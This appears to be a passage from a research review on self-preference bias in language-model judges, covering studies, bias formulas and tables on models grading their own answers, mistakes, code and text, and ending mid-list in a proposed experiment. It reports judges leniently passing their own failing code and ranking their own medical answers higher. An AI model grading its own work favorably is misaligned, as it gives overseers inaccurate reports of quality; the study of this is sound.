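*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) shows that raw scores can be misleading, because the apparent self-preference in them disappeared once the researchers added controls. Without these controls, GPT-5.5 gave its own answers an average score of 5.78 and other models' answers 4.92. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored their own answers significantly higher, while Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored theirs significantly lower.

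To separate bias from good judgment, researchers need an independent verdict on which answer is better. They can check math answers against known solutions and run tests on code. For open-ended questions, they usually rely on people or on the votes of other models.

Given such a verdict, Roytburg and colleagues describe a judge that compares its own answers with a rival's by three quantities:

- Accuracy, A, is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better.
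- Unearned credit, U, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse.
- Unrecognized merit, M, is the average probability that it votes against its own answer when that answer is better.

The bias is the judge's average vote for itself minus the share of votes it deserves, which is A. This works out as:

bias = (1 − A) · U − A · M

Suppose a judge's answer is better on 60% of questions, and the judge votes for its own answer 90% of the time when that answer is better and 40% of the time when it is worse. Then A = 0.6, U = 0.4 and M = 0.1, so the bias is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. Counting votes directly gives the same result, because the judge votes for its own answer on 70% of questions and that answer is better on 60%.

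This measure corrects for the quality of the answers but not for the skill of the judge. A judge that picks at random has no preference for its own answers, but because U = M = 0.5, its measured bias is 0.5 − A. It appears to favor itself by 20 percentage points if its answers are better 30% of the time, and to disfavor itself by the same amount if they are better 70% of the time.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with someone else's

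Guessing is a serious problem because the questions that reveal bias are also hard for the judge. A model that could not solve a problem may not recognize the right solution either, and will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by chance.

Roytburg and colleagues control for this by changing the author of the wrong answer. They take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a rival's and find another model whose answer to that question also lost to the same rival's. The judge then compares this substitute with the rival's answer. The question is just as hard as before, but the judge's own answer is no longer there to favor. The difference between the two votes is the excess:

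excess = P(vote for own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer)

They show each pair in both orders and average the results. When several substitutes are available, they average over those too. The table gives some of their results from rerunning the experiments of four earlier studies.

| Judge | Task | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Excess (points) |
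|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice exams | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Everyday requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Math | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Coding | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Translation | 42.4% | 39.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Math | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

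The excess was positive and statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task, and zero or negative in 21. In the 50 combinations that did not involve news summaries, judges voted for their own worse answers 38.8% of the time on average and for other models' worse answers 34.0% of the time, so most of the apparent self-preference was ordinary error.

The paper puts this at 89.6% but describes the figure in two incompatible ways. According to the abstract, the results that stay significant cover 89.6% of all self-preference, while the introduction attributes 89.6% of it to the judges' uncertainty. The detailed results support the introduction, since the control reduces the measured bias by an average of 89.6% across the 50 combinations without news summaries, and by 93.5% across all 54.

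Even so, the percentage makes the remaining bias look too small. Its baseline counts every vote for a judge's own worse answer as self-preference, including ordinary mistakes. It also averages in reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge prefers other models' wrong answers to its own. On the exam questions, for example, the reduction for Llama 3.2 3B was 167%, which offsets a good deal of the other judges' remaining bias in the average. The average excess of 4.8 percentage points is easier to interpret.

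The control can also reverse which judge looks more biased. On everyday requests, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion weights, voted for its own worse answers 49.8% of the time, and the 32-billion version did so 22.3% of the time. With the control, the small model's excess was −0.2 points and the larger model's was 11.9. The small model was close to guessing. The larger one made fewer mistakes, but made them more often in its own favor.

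The results for news summaries are less reliable. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both seemed to prefer other models' losing summaries to their own by about 18 to 23 points. But GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. Two summaries that lose to the same rival can still differ in quality, so GPT-4 may have voted for the substitutes because they were better. This is less of a problem for math, where the substitute answer is wrong.

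### Eight newer models rank one another's medical answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, instead compare how different judges rank the same answer. They gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba 620 clinical questions that US physicians had asked in practice. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers from best (1) to worst (8) without being told which model wrote each one.

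The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven:

Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from its own author

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, that model's bias is +2. Because all the judges rank the same answer, writing well does not by itself raise a model's bias score. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), out of a possible seven. All eight judges had a positive bias.

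One can work out the average ranks below from how often each judge placed its own answer above a competitor's.

| Judge | Rank from the other judges | Rank from itself | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 |
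| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also ranked them near the top, so its bias was only about a third of Sol's. Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less, on a scale of 0 to 5, than the other judges gave them, yet it ranked them first or second most of the time. Terra probably marks all answers strictly, which can hide a preference for its own answers when only scores are compared, so Ansari and colleagues rely on ranks.

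The bias did not depend much on the details of the task. It was +1.26 when the judges ranked 100 of the questions without scoring criteria. It ranged from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, varying much less between medical specialties than between judges. However, it was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62, when the models ranked simulated consultations with patients.

Answer Rank Bias has no substitute answer to control for guessing, but the ranks show how much guessing could contribute. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answer at 4.5 on average, so guessing moves weak answers up and strong answers down. The other judges placed Qwen3.8-27B's answers at 7.0, so random ranking alone would give it a bias of +2.5. A little guessing could therefore explain its measured bias of +0.32, and Qwen3.5-122B's +0.73.

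Guessing can't explain the other six results. Random ranking would give Sol a bias of about +0.2, far below its actual +2.94, and would give Opus 5 a bias of about −2.5.

The judges could still disagree with the panel for reasons other than favoring themselves. A model that wrongly classifies a drug as safe in pregnancy may recommend the drug and later approve of its own recommendation. It would approve of the same advice from any other source, so it is repeating an error rather than favoring itself. A judge might also have unusual but consistent standards that its own answers meet, or it might be right when the other seven are wrong. Comparing the rankings with those of physicians would help settle this, but Ansari and colleagues have not completed their physician review.

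### Yes-or-no criteria

Ranking answers leaves a lot of room for subjective judgment. Many newer evaluations instead give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't, such as "contains no commas." In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used 12 models as both authors and judges to test whether rubrics stop judges from favoring their own answers.

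One measure of self-preference uses criteria that an answer failed. It divides the rate at which a judge wrongly marks these criteria as met in its own answers by the average rate for answers from unrelated models. A judge that wrongly marks 30% of failed criteria as met in its own answers and 20% in unrelated models' answers has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On simple instructions that a program can check, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two of the 12 were clearly above 1. On programming problems, where each criterion was a test that the code had to pass, eight of the 12 were clearly above 1. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B, and 20 for GPT-5.

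GPT-5's high ratio doesn't measure how often it was wrong. A judge has a ratio of 20 if it passes 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models', but also if it passes 2% and 0.1%. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code in the study, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the denominator of its ratio, the rate at which it passed other models' failures, is probably small.

The bugs left by a model that programs well may also be harder to find. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. In the two hardest groups, GPT-5's ratio was still about 14. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, which is indistinguishable from no bias, but was higher in the easier groups. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the result. However, GPT-5 could have misread a problem in the same way both when writing the code and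 when checking it, which this control would not detect.

Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, which contains 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by people. Many of these criteria, such as whether an answer communicates well, are matters of opinion, so they took the majority vote of five judges as the correct verdict. They measured how much each judge's score for a model differed from the majority's, then subtracted the judge's average leniency toward all models. By this measure, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9.

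Most judges were much closer to neutral. The average bonus across all 12 was 1.4 points, and five judges gave themselves slightly less than the majority did. These averages may be a little low, since five of the 12 judges also voted in the majority that defined the correct verdict.

Yes-or-no criteria seem to limit the bias, but they do not eliminate it. On the simple instructions, judges favored their own answers much more when they compared two answers directly than when they checked criteria one at a time.

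### Are stronger judges fairer?

The evidence doesn't show that more capable judges are less biased. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias, and good judges could be biased for or against their own answers.

The researchers had 20 models answer the same 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones. It saw every pair in both orders, and its vote counted only if it picked the same answer both times.

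A fair judge would not necessarily pick its own answer half the time under this rule, because it may change its mind when the order changes. The researchers therefore had each judge compare equally good answers by other models too. In each pair, they designated one answer as the target and measured how often the judge picked it in both orders. The bias is the difference between the two rates:

bias = rate of picking its own answer − rate of picking the target

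Some of the results were:

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Picks the target | Bias (points) | Correct on clearly unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

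Eight of the 20 models significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly favored others', and three were close to neutral. The average bias was only +1.7 points. The last column shows how often each judge picked the better answer when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points. The five judges in the table were about equally good at this, but their biases differed by more than 50 points.

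Subtracting the second rate does not remove a judge's general preferences for style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Either answer in a pair can be the target, so the second rate is half the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. A judge that writes and prefers long answers would still show a positive bias, even if it liked everyone's long answers equally. Style preferences could also explain the negative results, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 may prefer a style that it doesn't use by default.

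These results seem to conflict with Roytburg and colleagues' finding that larger Qwen2.5 models were more biased. But the Qwen2.5 models differ mainly in size, whereas Yang and colleagues compared models from many companies, whose training differs more. Those training differences could easily hide an effect of size.

A model's bias can also vary by task. Sonnet 4.5 strongly disfavored its own answers to everyday requests, but in Pombal and colleagues' study it was more lenient toward its own failing code than toward other models'. A judge that is neutral on one task may therefore need retesting before it is used for another.

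### Favoring relatives

A judge can favor a model from its own family without grading itself. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (September 2026) tested this with a larger and a smaller model from each of four open families, and no judge graded its own text. They collected 9,312 verdicts on answers to 194 prompts and measured how much support each family's answers got from a judge in the same family and from judges in the other three.

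| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from other judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families is a poor test of self-preference, because the result mostly reflects the quality of the answers. By that measure, Qwen seems to favor itself by 16 points and Yi not at all, but Qwen's answers were the strongest in the study and Yi's were the weakest.

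Differences in answer quality do not seem to explain the corrected results. Two people independently compared some of the answers, and adjusting for the verdicts they shared did not reduce the effect. The true effect could be larger than the average of 6.7 points. The judges reversed their choice in 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the researchers counted those pairs as ties, which hides any preference in them. In the remaining pairs, the difference was 21 points, but those pairs are not a fair sample because some judges contributed many more of them than others.

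Text from a judge's own model family was also more predictable to that judge. When Awuni and colleagues took this into account, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. This is consistent with judges preferring familiar text, though it doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

Ansari and colleagues' medical rankings suggest that much of what looks like self-preference is a preference for models from the same company. On average, judges ranked answers from their own company's two models 1.27 positions higher than judges from other companies did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so the researchers do not draw a conclusion about the company's other model. But if both of their figures are simple averages, the two effects can be separated with basic algebra.

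Let a be the advantage that a judge gives its own answers over the ranks from other companies' judges, and b the advantage it gives its sibling's answers. The family figure is the average of the two, so (a + b)/2 = 1.27. Answer Rank Bias compares the judge with seven other judges, including the sibling, which also favors the judge's answers, so a − b/7 = 1.22. Solving these equations gives a ≈ 1.4 and b ≈ 1.2. The models favored their siblings' answers almost as much as their own.

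A judge might also favor answers written in its own character, whichever model produced them. In G.'s experiments, Llama claimed different texts as its own depending on the character it was playing, and a judge's preferences might also depend on its character. The family studies can't test this because they don't vary the judge's character separately from the model. Ansari and colleagues, for example, told all eight judges to act as an expert US physician. To test this directly, one model could write and judge answers in several characters.

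### How large is the bias under the strictest control?

The hardest innocent explanation to rule out is that a judge repeats its own mistake. To address this, Roytburg and colleagues ran a check on the math, exam and coding questions, using only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. A judge repeating its mistake would then be no more likely to vote for its own version than for the substitute's.

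Averaged over those tasks, three of the 11 judges still favored their own version: Llama 3.3 70B by 13 percentage points, Qwen2.5-32B by 12 and Qwen2.5-72B by 8. The other eight showed no excess preference for their own version or preferred the other model's, and the average across all 11 was close to zero. These figures are approximate because the large models made few mistakes to test and the averages reported alongside this check do not fully match the paper's main results.

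The best estimate for the average judge is therefore an excess of zero to five percentage points on questions where its own answer is worse. For some larger models, the excess is 10 points or more. The effect on a final score is smaller because the excess applies only to those questions. If a judge and its rival are equally strong, the judge's answer is worse half the time, so an excess of 4.8 points adds 2.4 points to its win rate. Llama 3.3 70B's 23-point excess on exam questions would add nearly 12 points.

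Even 2.4 points can change a ranking. Awuni and colleagues examined a snapshot of the AlpacaEval leaderboard and found a median gap of 1.1 points between neighbors in the top ten.

The strictest check covered only open models from 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own medical answers almost three places higher than other judges did, which suggests a larger bias than most of those models had. Having Sol judge other models' answers with the same errors as its own would show how much of that preference is for its own text.

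## Does recognizing its own text cause a model to favor it?

Recognizing its own text can cause a model to favor it, but researchers haven't shown that recognition is the usual reason judge models favor their own answers. Training a model to recognize its own text often makes it rank that text higher, and judges tend to give higher scores to work labeled as their own. In ordinary use, judges get neither the training nor the label. Some of their bias in that setting comes from repeating their own mistakes, and some may come from favoring text that is more predictable to them.

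### Four explanations

Recognition and self-preference often occur together. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), the correlation between them was 0.63 across about 6,700 cases in which a judge's own answer was wrong. Such a link has at least four possible explanations, which make different predictions.

- Recognition causes preference. The judge notices that an answer is its own and marks it up. If so, a model that gets better at recognizing its text should become more biased, and a model that mistakes another's answer for its own should favor that answer.
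- Preference causes claims of authorship. The judge likes an answer for some other reason and, when asked, says that it wrote it. Changing what the judge likes should then change what it claims, but better recognition should leave its preferences alone.
- Predictable text causes both. The judge likes text with low perplexity and also takes it for its own. Self-preference should disappear when the texts are equally predictable.
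- Shared errors cause the preference. A judge that made a mistake while writing makes it again while grading. It should be just as lenient toward another model's answer with the same mistake.

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, a judge might favor its own answers because of shared errors and also claim to have written whatever answers it likes.

### Training a model to recognize its text

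Panickssery and colleagues changed how well GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognized their own text and measured the effect on their preferences. They trained copies of each model on 2, 10 or 500 examples to answer "1" or "2" correctly when asked which of two news summaries the model had written. As controls, they trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. Then they asked every copy which summary it had written and, separately, which it preferred.

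The table shows some results for GPT-3.5. Each score is the average probability that a copy gave to its own summary, so 0.5 means no recognition or no preference.

| Training | Recognition (BBC) | Preference (BBC) | Recognition (CNN, Daily Mail) | Preference (CNN, Daily Mail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Recognition, 10 BBC examples | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Recognition, 500 BBC examples | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
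| Recognition, 500 CNN and Daily Mail examples | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Length, CNN and Daily Mail | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Vowel count, CNN and Daily Mail | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Preference rose almost linearly with recognition, even on news sources that the training had not covered. The control copies fell on the same line. Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that recognition causes preference.

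The last two rows suggest a simpler explanation. Those copies had no training on authorship or quality, yet both of their scores on CNN and Daily Mail summaries fell below 0.2. The two questions had nearly the same wording and the same two possible answers, so GPT-3.5 may have learned one way of choosing between summaries and used it for both. For example, a copy that always picks the longer summary gets the same score on both questions. Similarly, a copy trained to pick its own summary might keep picking it when asked which is better, without rating it any higher. If every copy chose the same way on both questions, each copy's two scores would match, and all the copies would fall on the line.

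The researchers also checked whether the training had improved the models' summaries, which could have made them easier to pick out. They found no improvement, as judges' average preference for the new summaries over the old ones was 0.46. But this doesn't test whether a model identifies the text it prefers as its own, which depends on its preferences, not on whether its writing improved.

Llama 2's results were less consistent. According to the paper, both models passed 90% accuracy after 500 examples. Yet after training on 500 BBC examples, Llama 2's average recognition score on BBC summaries was 0.45, down from 0.51 before training. Panickssery and colleagues don't claim to have proved their hypothesis. They write that proof would need tools for examining the mechanism inside the model, and that a measure of self-preference should account for which summary is actually better.

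In August 2026, St. Amand and colleagues reported a similar experiment with a more demanding measure of preference. They used a few hundred examples to train three models to recognize their own text. Each model then ranked its own answers among other models' answers to the 805 everyday instructions in AlpacaEval. After training on paired tests with everyday conversations, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher than before, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Training on individual tests had smaller effects, 0.14 and 0.37 places respectively. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower than before in five of seven training conditions, although it chose its own text more often when asked directly which of two texts was better.

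Ranking a set of answers is a different task from choosing "1" or "2", so a habit of answering in a certain way is less likely to explain this result. The researchers also trained models to claim someone else's text. GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim Qwen's text and then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. Qwen learned to claim the text of the larger GPT-OSS 120B and then ranked that model's answers 0.33 places higher.

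This is the best evidence that recognition can cause preference, because the models came to favor whichever text they had learned to call their own. It rules out that training only made them more sensitive to style in general. But they could still have learned to pick one style whenever they compared answers, in which case the label "yours" in training would not matter.

### Does predictability explain the bias?

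Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favor familiar text, and that a model's own text is the most familiar to it. They used conversations and human votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. For each pair of answers, they computed how predictable each answer was to the judge, given the user's question, and compared the judge's votes with the human votes.

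Four of the six models tested this way favored low-perplexity (more predictable) answers more strongly than people did. The comparison with human votes matters because predictable answers may also be clearer, in which case a judge would be right to prefer them.

If predictability is all that matters, a vote should depend only on Δ, the difference in perplexity between answers A and B:

P(vote for A | Δ, judge wrote A) = P(vote for A | Δ, another model wrote A)

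As judges, the same four models favored predictable answers about equally whether or not they had written them.

GPT-4 had by far the largest bias, agreeing with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The study couldn't test whether low perplexity explains this bias because the researchers couldn't obtain GPT-4's perplexities. Another model, oasst-pythia-12b, favored predictable text but slightly underrated its own answers, which is hard to explain if low perplexity is enough to cause self-preference. Wataoka and colleagues later found that several Llama models also favored predictable answers more than people did, but those tests didn't include any of the Llama models' own answers.

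*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of judges comparing answers in different languages, found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between an answer's relative perplexity and the judge's preference for it. Perplexity therefore accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. The judge also favored English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same, so other features of the text must matter.

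Pombal and colleagues tested whether predictability explains self-preference, using nine open models as judges. They sorted all the answers by how predictable they were to each judge and looked at the most predictable quarter. Their self-preference ratio compares a judge's leniency toward its own failures with its leniency toward unrelated models' failures. If predictability explained the bias, the ratio in that quarter should have been 1. It was 1.48 on programming problems from LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on the medical conversations in HealthBench and 0.94 on the simple instructions in IFEval.

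The result for programming suggests that predictability is not the only cause, but the matching is rough, so a judge's own code could still be more predictable than other code in the same quarter. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.61. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers for a reliable comparison.

Predictability may still contribute to models' preference for their own text, as Wataoka and colleagues' results suggest, but it poorly explains which texts models label as their own. Llama 3 8B's labels barely correlated with perplexity, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labeled famous passages as not its own even though it could predict them very easily.

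### Recognized mistakes and repeated mistakes

Pombal and colleagues also asked the nine judges whether they had written each answer. They then calculated the same ratio separately for the answers that a judge recognized as its own and those that it wrote but did not recognize.

| Task | Ratio for recognized answers | Ratio for unrecognized answers |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 1.88 | 0.72 |
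| Simple instructions (IFEval) | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 1.01 | 0.78 |

On programming tasks, judges were 88% more likely to wrongly pass their own code when they recognized it than to wrongly pass unrelated models' code. They were 28% less likely to wrongly pass their own code if they did not recognize it. On simple instructions, recognition made almost no difference.

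The pattern for code could arise because judges favor programs they recognize as their own, or because they claim programs they already favor. A judge that wrongly believes a program works may say it wrote the program because of that belief. Wang and colleagues saw a similar tendency in Gemini and GPT-5.2, which claimed successful coding attempts more readily than failed ones. Pombal and colleagues sorted the answers by what the judges said and didn't change what the judges believed, so the table can't show whether recognition or preference came first.

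Shared errors could also produce large biases on code. GPT-5, the most extreme judge in the study, wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models' programs. A model that misreads a problem will write the wrong program and then approve it. This may be common, because a capable model usually fixes the mistakes it notices before it answers.

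The researchers checked whether GPT-5 was just failing harder tests by comparing it with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program. But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so the comparison doesn't rule out a repeated misreading.

Extra reasoning did not remove the bias. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at low, medium or high effort instead of its default setting, its accuracy on simple instructions rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. Reasoning might help the judge catch careless errors but not the errors it also made as an author. The confidence intervals overlap, so this evidence is only suggestive.

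An error that a judge overlooks creates self-preference only if it is more common in the judge's own answers than in other models'. Overlooking errors that every model makes would make the judge lenient toward all of them. Pombal and colleagues found such shared errors. When all the models had failed a test, judges from five companies tended to pass the same failures, with an agreement of 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

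In Roytburg and colleagues' strictest check, most judges showed no extra preference for their own wrong answer over another model's answer with the same mistake. This is the strongest evidence that repeated mistakes explain much of the bias on questions with a correct answer, though not all of it.

They can't explain why a judge prefers its own reply to an everyday request when there may be no mistake in either reply, but a shared taste might. Lehr and colleagues suggest that a model could consider a certain style good and therefore write in it. It would then prefer that style no matter who used it.

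### Telling a judge what it wrote

Researchers can bypass recognition by telling the judge who wrote a text. If a false label changes the score of the same text, the judge's belief about authorship affects its scoring.

Panickssery and colleagues labeled each summary with an author's name, either correctly or with the names swapped. Without labels, GPT-4 gave its own BBC summaries an average preference of 0.71. Correct labels raised this slightly to 0.73, while swapped labels cut it to 0.32, so GPT-4 favored the summaries that carried its name. On summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, swapping the labels only lowered the preference from 0.94 to 0.89. The BBC summaries were one sentence long and the others three or four lines, so GPT-4 may have relied more on the name when it had less text to judge. Swapping the labels did not affect Llama 2's preference on either set.

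Model names also have reputations, so GPT-4 might favor the label "GPT-4" because people praise that model, without recognizing the name as its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoids this problem by using only the phrases "your own selection" and "another language model".

In that study, ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and repeated this 30 times. The models didn't write stories, so the selections contained none of their own wording. Their choices were still distinctive enough that a simple program could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time.

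The judges first scored the selections without labels. They did not favor their own overall, once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. The researchers then took pairs of selections that a judge had scored about equally, one its own and one another model's, and had the judge score each under both labels, "your own" and "another language model". On a scale of 1 to 7, the "your own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label. The true source made a difference of only 0.02 points, which was not significant.

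All ten judges gave higher scores under the "your own" label. For six of them, the "your own" label raised scores above the unlabeled level and the other label lowered them below it. A second test used research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "your own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

The paper argues that these results count against the predictability explanation, because judges did not favor their own unlabeled selections, which should have been more familiar to them. That argument is weak because a list of someone else's sentences in random order may be equally unpredictable to every judge, and the researchers did not measure perplexity. The selections also gave judges little to recognize and no factual errors to repeat, so the lack of bias fits several of the explanations.

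Lehr and colleagues changed the model's stated identity instead of the label on the text. In a system prompt, they identified GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash either correctly or as a competitor. The models then matched good and bad words with the names of two AI models.

GPT-4o made the match that favored GPT over Gemini 53% of the time when given no identity, close to chance. This rose to 94% when the prompt said it was ChatGPT and fell to 0.2% when the prompt said it was Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less in the same comparison, from 99% to 56%. Both also favored an invented model called Kingo when the prompt said they were Kingo, so reputation can't be the whole cause.

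The effect also appeared in practical advice. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as Gemini instead of ChatGPT, its safety rating for a medical chatbot built on Gemini rose from 4.61 to 5.12 out of 7. The two models favored the option linked to their stated identity in 20 of 24 tests involving job candidates, security software and medical chatbots.

Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were not just playing a role, because telling them to be neutral barely reduced the bias. But a model can play a partisan character who claims to be neutral. The study shows that a stated identity can shape a model's preferences, but since the models never judged their own text, it doesn't show that models infer authorship when grading.

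### Why revealing names made little difference

Ansari and colleagues found that judges favored their own answers slightly less when they could see which model wrote each answer. They repeated the rankings on 200 of their medical questions with the author model's name above each answer. Judges ranked their own answers 1.24 positions higher than other judges did when the names were hidden, and 1.15 positions higher when the names were visible. All eight judges still favored their own answers with the names visible.

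Ansari and colleagues conclude that the bias reflects an affinity for a model's own output more than recognition of the model. That goes beyond the evidence, because a judge may already recognize its own style without seeing a name, in which case the correct name adds no information. Similarly, Panickssery and colleagues found that correct labels hardly changed GPT-4's preferences and only false ones had a large effect, but Ansari and colleagues did not test false names.

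The judges may also not have recognized their own names. Models without a system prompt often know their family but not their exact version, so GPT-5.6 Sol might not know that the label "GPT-5.6 Sol" refers to it. A judge that did recognize its name might try to correct for favoritism, which could explain the small decrease. To help distinguish these possibilities, a test could replace the names with "your own answer" and "another model's answer", with the labels correct in half the cases and false in the other half.

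### How the results might fit together

A judge's belief that it wrote a text can raise the score it gives. We still need to know whether judges form such beliefs when nobody mentions authorship, and how often those beliefs are correct.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In St. Amand and colleagues' paired tests, most models did better than chance against an equally strong rival. Suppose a judge picks out its own text in 60% of pairs and responds to its belief as it would to a label, giving 0.43 points more to the text it takes for its own. Its own text would gain 0.43 points on its rival in 60% of pairs and lose 0.43 in the other 40%:

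0.6 × 0.43 − 0.4 × 0.43 ≈ 0.09 points

That is very little on a seven-point scale. With perfect recognition, the advantage would be the full 0.43 points. Recognition could therefore contribute slightly to the bias of a judge that barely beats chance at recognizing its own text, and more to the bias of one that recognizes it reliably.

The best current models can nearly always tell which of the big three companies produced a text, but rarely which version of that company's model. A judge that relied on this ability would favor other models from its own company almost as much as itself, which is roughly what Ansari and colleagues' rankings show. But models from one company probably also share tastes and errors, which could also explain the pattern.

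Recognition is a weaker explanation for judges that underrate their own work. In Yang and colleagues' study, nine of 20 models favored other models' answers over equally good ones of their own. Yet no judge in the label study gave lower scores to work labeled as its own. Unless those nine models mistook other models' answers for their own, something else must have caused their bias, such as a preference for a style they don't write in by default.

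Paired tests give good support to the explanation that preference causes claims of authorship. Davidson and colleagues found that models made much the same choices whether asked which answer was theirs or which they preferred. St. Amand and colleagues found a looser link in individual tests, where a model's preference for its own text accounted for between 4% and 75% of the variation in its recognition, depending on the kind of text. This explanation may account for much of the correlation between recognition and self-preference, but not for where the preference comes from. Training GPT-OSS and Qwen to claim another model's text also changed their rankings, which this explanation doesn't predict.

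On questions with a correct answer, the best-supported explanation for a model favoring its own text is that it makes the same errors when judging as when writing. How predictable the model finds the text seems to be a partial cause at most. On open-ended tasks, the main candidate explanations are that the model recognizes its own text and that it prefers the qualities its own writing tends to have.

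### An experiment that would separate them

A decisive experiment would use an open model as the judge, so that researchers could train it and change its internal activity. They would first collect pairs of answers, one from the judge and one from another model, that have the same errors, are equally predictable to the judge and get equal ratings from people. If the judge doesn't favor its own answers in these pairs, errors, predictability or real differences in quality were enough to explain the original bias.

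If it still does, the researchers could train copies of the judge in three ways:

- One copy learns to pick out its own text when asked, "Which of these did you write?"
- Another learns to pick out the same text when asked, "Which of these did Author K write?"
- A third learns to prefer an arbitrary style, such as very short sentences, with no mention of authorship.

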